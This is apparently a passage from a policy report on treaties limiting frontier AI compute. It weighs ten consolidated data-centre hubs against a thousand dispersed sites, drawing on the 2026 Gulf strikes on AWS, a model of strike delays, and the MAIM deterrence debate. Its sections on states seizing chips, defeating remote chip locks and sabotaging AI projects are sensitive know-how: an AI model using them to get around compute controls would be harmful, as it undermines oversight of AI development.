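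The Emirati company G42 is building the campus, and American companies are to operate data centers there. The Emirati government promised to align its security rules with American ones and to prevent diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Each allotment amounts to almost 90,000 H100-equivalents, a little less than one hub in the example. The department required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions but did not publish those conditions in full.

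An earlier deal, Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42, shows more clearly what such terms can include. G42 accepted an American board member and gave explicit assurances about how it would be run, according to War on the Rocks. White House officials welcomed the deal because it pushed G42 to end its ties with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

The Gulf governments could seize the AI chips in data-centre campuses on their land. American operators could shut down the systems they run, and Washington could withhold licences for new chips. The published terms are meant to keep the technology away from China. They give China no right to inspect the campuses and no way to switch them off, so this arrangement is not neutral custody. The terms are still evidence that wealthy hosts will accept intrusive conditions in return for chips.

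Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), published in August as the first of a series, asks which equipment and which kinds of work belong in which countries, and on what conditions. It raises several questions that any host agreement would have to answer:

- Can the host's courts or security services legally force the operator to hand over data or change how the site runs?
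- Could the host use the owner's dependence on the site as leverage in an unrelated dispute?
- Does an American company or a local one control the site, and what work does it do there?
- Who protects the site in a war, and could they actually do it?

A host country may not need soldiers to take control of a site. A court order could give it access to a model or halt a job without moving the chips. The host could grant the site legal immunity by treaty, as CERN's hosts have done, but the operator would then need to answer to another authority.

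An owner could limit its dependence on any one host by spreading its hubs among several countries. If the example country put each of its ten hubs in a different country, no host could seize more than a tenth of its chips. Inspectors would still have only ten sites to supervise. If a host refused to renew the arrangement, the damage would also be smaller, although moving even one hub would be expensive.

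Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host can guarantee physical safety, and Iranian drone strikes on Gulf data centers in March 2026 showed the risk. An ordinary owner would respond with air defences and underground halls. But Plan A requires its foreign data centers to remain exposed to the rival power, so the parties would have to forbid such defences against each other while still protecting the chips from everyone else.

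## Attacks on data centers and models of disabling them

Gathering chips in a few hubs makes them easier for a host government to seize, but also easier for other governments to disable. How much the second effect offsets the first depends partly on how long a damaged data center stays out of use and whether its work can continue elsewhere. The 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, possibly the first wartime attacks on such facilities, provide some evidence on both points.

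### The Gulf strikes

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and the next day Iranian drones hit data centers run by Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that, according to AWS, drones directly struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* notes that AWS had first mentioned only "objects" that caused sparks and a fire. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

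AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centers that back each other up. In the Emirates, the strikes impaired two of the three zones. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual redundancy failed because several sites were damaged at the same time.

| | Early March | Mid-September |
|---|---|---|
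| Emirates, first zone | Working, with some indirect effects | AWS still restoring it |
| Emirates, second zone | Significantly impaired | Data and resources lost |
| Emirates, third zone | Significantly impaired | AWS still restoring it |
| Bahrain | One facility damaged | Data and resources lost across the region |

Conditions in both regions worsened after the first attack. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Iran hit them several times. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second zone in Bahrain went down in April, which took the whole region offline. On April 30, AWS expected recovery to take several months. On September 15, it gave up on restoring data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in the second Emirati zone. It promised its next update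 on Bahrain for early 2027.

Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that, according to AWS, most customers had resumed operations in other regions using backups or data they could still reach. Customers who waited had fewer options, and by early September workloads in Bahrain could neither run nor move, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status page from the American database company MongoDB.

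These events show that a modest attack can put an undefended data center out of use for more than six months. They are weaker evidence about how long a government in breach of an agreement would need to restore one. Amazon was repairing civilian buildings in a war zone, and its customers could go elsewhere. A government attempting a breakout would accept more danger to its workers and would not care about customers' data. For comparison, xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, starting from an existing site.

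AWS's announcements also concern access to data and resources, so they don't establish how many processors the strikes destroyed. If a strike on a hub ruined the building but spared most of the racks, the government could truck the racks to another hall. If that hall were ready, the move would take about three and a half weeks by the earlier estimate, so the strike would cause roughly the same delay that dispersal would have provided from the start. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, an older data center would need rebuilding first if the racks drew more than 100 kilowatts each.

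A training run can move even more easily than a bank's software, because developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model so that they can resume after a fault. A government that had seized ten hubs and kept a recent copy at each would lose little more than the work done since the last copy if one hub were disabled. The other parties would have to disable all ten to stop the run.

### How much delay strikes could cause

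A quantitative model published in July 2026 estimates how far strikes on computing capacity would set back the United States or China in a race to superintelligence. It first sets the amount of "effective" computation needed for a given level of AI, counting better software as extra hardware. For example, a new method that halves the operations needed for a given level of performance doubles effective computation. The model then projects each country's stock of chips and the software progress those chips would support. Finally, it removes the chips lost in a strike and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

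| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50% to 90% of the country's current capacity | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain only | The few factories that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Both | A similar peak, but late attacks work better |
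| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new capacity every month | Much longer delays |

The delays in these scenarios range from about one to five years, and no strike in the last year before superintelligence gained more than three years. The delays are limited mainly because computing capacity keeps growing. As long as each year adds more capacity than the last, even losing 90% of today's stock soon matters little. The government can also give 90% of the surviving chips to its leading AI company and use them all for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the strikes in the medium scenario, and after a minimal strike it can leave the leading project with more chips than it would otherwise have had.

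The author estimates that an effective attack would involve at least several dozen data centers and factories. The estimate extrapolates from Epoch AI's data on large clusters and assumes that companies keep concentrating their chips. It may be too low today, because Epoch AI's 99 large sites cover only about 46% of deployed capacity, and destroying 90% could mean reaching hundreds of smaller data centers. The model takes the share of chips destroyed as an input, so dispersal wouldn't change its estimate of the delay from losing 90% of them, but an attacker would have to reach many more sites.

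An agreement would change the results in ways the model does not cover. Under a complete halt, no new chips would replace the lost ones. A government that had seized every site would also have no civilian chips left to redirect. Strikes should then do more lasting damage, although better training methods could still offset some of it.

Yet even 90% is not enough to stop a run of the size considered here. The next table uses the example country's figures and assumes that all the surviving chips work as one cluster.

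| Chips disabled | H100-equivalents left | Hubs to disable | Dispersed sites to disable | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 28 hours |
| 50% | 500,000 | 5 | 500 | 2.3 days |
| 90% | 100,000 | 9 | 900 | 12 days |
| 99% | 10,000 | 9 and most of the tenth | 990 | 116 days |
| 99.7% | 3,000 | 9 and nearly all of the tenth | 997 | About a year |

The survivors of a dispersed layout would also need links or a common hall before they could work together. But the table shows why a partial success is worth so little against hubs. Suppose that each attempt to disable a site works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten hubs survives is:

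1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

That hub could finish the run alone. At the same success rate, about 50 of the thousand small sites would survive, and they would need 23 days of computing after the government had brought them together. But reaching a thousand sites that reliably would be far harder, and the other parties could try again at a surviving hub.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument for relying on vulnerable data centers comes from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. In 2025 they predicted that a great power would fear for its survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone, and would sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think the leading AI powers are already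 in it.

The argument for deterrence by sabotage assumes that AI data centers are easier to attack than to defend. Because they are expensive, exposed and slow to replace, a state racing for dominance has to expect its rivals to wreck them, and should then prefer to develop AI on terms those rivals accept. Supporters say governments should make the threat credible by preparing the means of sabotage and stating in advance how they would escalate. On this view, consolidating chips in a few hubs is useful because no state can protect those hubs well.

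AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to act before its rival's project succeeds. The state will act too late if it misses the signs of danger, and if it misreads them it will attack a country that was doing nothing unusual.

In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, which published the draft treaty, accepts that the argument frames the strategic situation correctly but doubts that the threat of sabotage would remain a deterrent. It finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and it questions whether sabotage could prevent a rival from making progress. Because both sides would be uncertain and the stakes immense, their calculations could shift suddenly.

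A treaty could fix part of this by replacing a vague fear of "dominance" with numbers of operations, registers of chips and an obligation to admit inspectors. A government that expels resident inspectors from a hub has clearly broken the agreement. With a thousand small sites, the first sign of a seizure may be that a few dozen instruments stop reporting, which could equally be due to a storm or a network fault. Hubs thus make a seizure easier to recognize and leave fewer places to disable. Secret diversion remains ambiguous under either layout.

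Carrying out the threat of force would be no less dangerous under the treaty. Critics warn of massive retaliation, and the July model suggests that China, for example, would strike the United States only if it believed that superintelligence was close, that the United States would use it to disempower China, and that the risk of nuclear war was worth accepting. The author considers a preemptive Chinese strike almost infeasible anyway, because China would have more targets to reach and less ability to project force overseas. If only the United States can carry out the threat, it is a poor basis for an agreement between the two countries.

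A rival may also have better options than an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that China could very likely steal an American model and could keep nuclear forces able to survive a first strike. Both would reduce its need to destroy data centers. Theft helps a government whose main fear is falling behind, but not one that thinks the model is too dangerous to exist. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of this debate from an American think tank, breaks the argument for deterrence into three linked claims, each with its own critics. If any of the three is weak, hubs lose much of the protection that their vulnerability is supposed to provide.

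### Three ways to respond to a seizure

Suppose the example country's government expels the inspectors and seizes all the country's permitted chips. The other parties can try to cut off power or network connections, disable the chips remotely, or use force.

| Response | Ten hubs | A thousand dispersed sites | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | 10 places | 1,000 places, or the new hall if the government gathers the chips | At once, until backup power takes over |
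| Cutting outside network links | 10 places, but training inside each hub continues | Enough links to stop the sites training together | At once, until the government restores the links |
| Remote disabling | No places | No places | As soon as current approvals expire |
| Force | 10 places | 1 new hall if the chips move there, 100 sites if they train over a network, 1,000 to stop every site | Hours or days after a decision |

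By the earlier estimates, the other parties would have 12 days to stop a run of 10^26 operations at one hub, and 28 to 36 days if the same number of chips were dispersed. None of these responses is likely to prevent a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, which a hub can finish in hours. The other parties can only deter or punish a breach that small.

Short of an attack, the other parties can cut off a site's electricity only if they have people there or control its supply. Staff of an international operator could shut down a hub in minutes if they acted before the host's police reached them. The host would then try to restart it, and most data centers have backup generators, so the shutdown might last only a few hours unless the staff could also lock the chips. Such staffing is affordable for ten hubs but not for a thousand sites.

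Cutting network connections is the only response that works better when chips are dispersed. A hundred small sites training one model depend on the links between them, so the other parties could stop the joint run by cutting those links, without disabling every site. Each site could still train a smaller model alone. A hub can keep training even when it is disconnected from outside networks.

**Remote disabling.** Chips that needed regular approval to keep running could be disabled almost equally well in both layouts. With daily approvals, 395,000 chips would stop within a day once approvals ended, whether they were in ten buildings or a thousand. To use them again, the government would have to defeat the locks. It could study a few chips in a laboratory, but would then have to apply the method to every chip it wanted, which would be quicker if they were all in one place. No current lock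 has been shown to withstand such an attempt. If one were, the parties could choose a layout mainly by the cost of inspection, which would be lower for hubs.

**Force.** Until then, hubs seem most useful for a response by force, since an attacker would have to hit ten sites rather than a thousand. A smaller attack may also be less likely to start a wider war. The July model's write-up suggests that an attacker could present a small, decisive strike as a limited action and pair it with negotiations, which would be hard to believe if the attack hit hundreds of sites.

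But comparing ten hubs with a thousand small sites overstates the hubs' advantage. A government with dispersed chips and slow links must gather the chips before it can complete a large run. The other parties would then have to disable the one hall where it gathers them within about 36 days, instead of ten hubs within 12. If the government filled ten halls, it would only have recreated the hub layout after a delay. Hubs still have the advantage that everyone already knows where they are. A secret destination, or fast cables between the small sites, would remove much of the benefit of dispersal.

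Easier disabling therefore only partly offsets easier seizure, and by how much depends on the violator. Against a country that can't retaliate seriously, the other parties could plausibly decide and act within 12 days, and the hub layout would be safe enough. Against the United States or China, they might hesitate much longer, so an extra 24 days would help them more than having fewer targets that they wouldn't dare to attack.

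### Attacks in bad faith

Anyone able to reach a vulnerable hub can attack it, whether or not its owner has broken an agreement. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the Gulf strikes and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. The strikes had nothing to do with limits on AI. Countries outside an agreement could likewise attack hubs that the parties had left exposed to reassure one another.

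A party could also invent or exaggerate a violation to weaken its rival. Suppose two countries each have a million H100-equivalents in ten hubs. If one disabled five of the other's hubs, it would have twice its rival's computing capacity. Five attacks on dispersed sites would remove half a percent of the rival's chips. Dispersal therefore gives more protection both to honest countries against such attacks and to dishonest ones against a justified response.

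Owners will probably try to harden their hubs after the Gulf strikes. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centers, and the July model's author expects that a country under attack would disperse its AI projects into hardened facilities. A hardened hub could be the worst layout for an agreement, because the host could still seize it in an afternoon but the other parties would find it much harder to disable. An agreement that relied on force would have to limit hardening, as Plan A would, and governments that had watched the Gulf strikes would be reluctant to accept such limits.

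Remote locks avoid some of this conflict because their designers can choose who holds the keys. A hub could have thick walls and air defences against outsiders while the parties could still disable its chips remotely. But a party acting in bad faith could use the keys to idle all of a rival's chips at once, whether the chips were dispersed or consolidated. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce that risk but slow the response to a real seizure.

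### People near the sites

Force would also endanger people who had no part in the decision to break the agreement, and attacking every site in a dispersed layout would endanger far more of them than attacking the hubs. Under the staffing assumptions used for running costs, a hub employs about 50 technicians and guards, with perhaps a dozen on duty at a time. Ten hubs would have about 125 people on duty, plus the resident inspectors if the government had not expelled them. A thousand small sites with two people each would have 2,000, and many of those sites would be in towns, close to the users they serve.

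A warning before an attack would let people leave. A hub completes less than a tenth of a 10^26 training run in a day, so a day's notice would usually make little difference to the other parties if they acted early in the run. But the government could use the day to copy the unfinished model elsewhere or order the staff to stay. An agreement could also lower the risk to people by requiring hubs to be well away from homes, which is easier to arrange for ten sites than for a thousand.

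Distance from a data center does not protect the people who rely on its computers. The Gulf strikes interrupted banking and payments for customers who may not have known where the servers were. Other governments would find it harder to disable a hub in good conscience if it ran a country's hospitals and payment systems alongside its AI research, and a government planning a breakout might put those services there for that reason. Drafters could require essential services to keep working copies at other sites and to prove in regular drills that they can switch to them.
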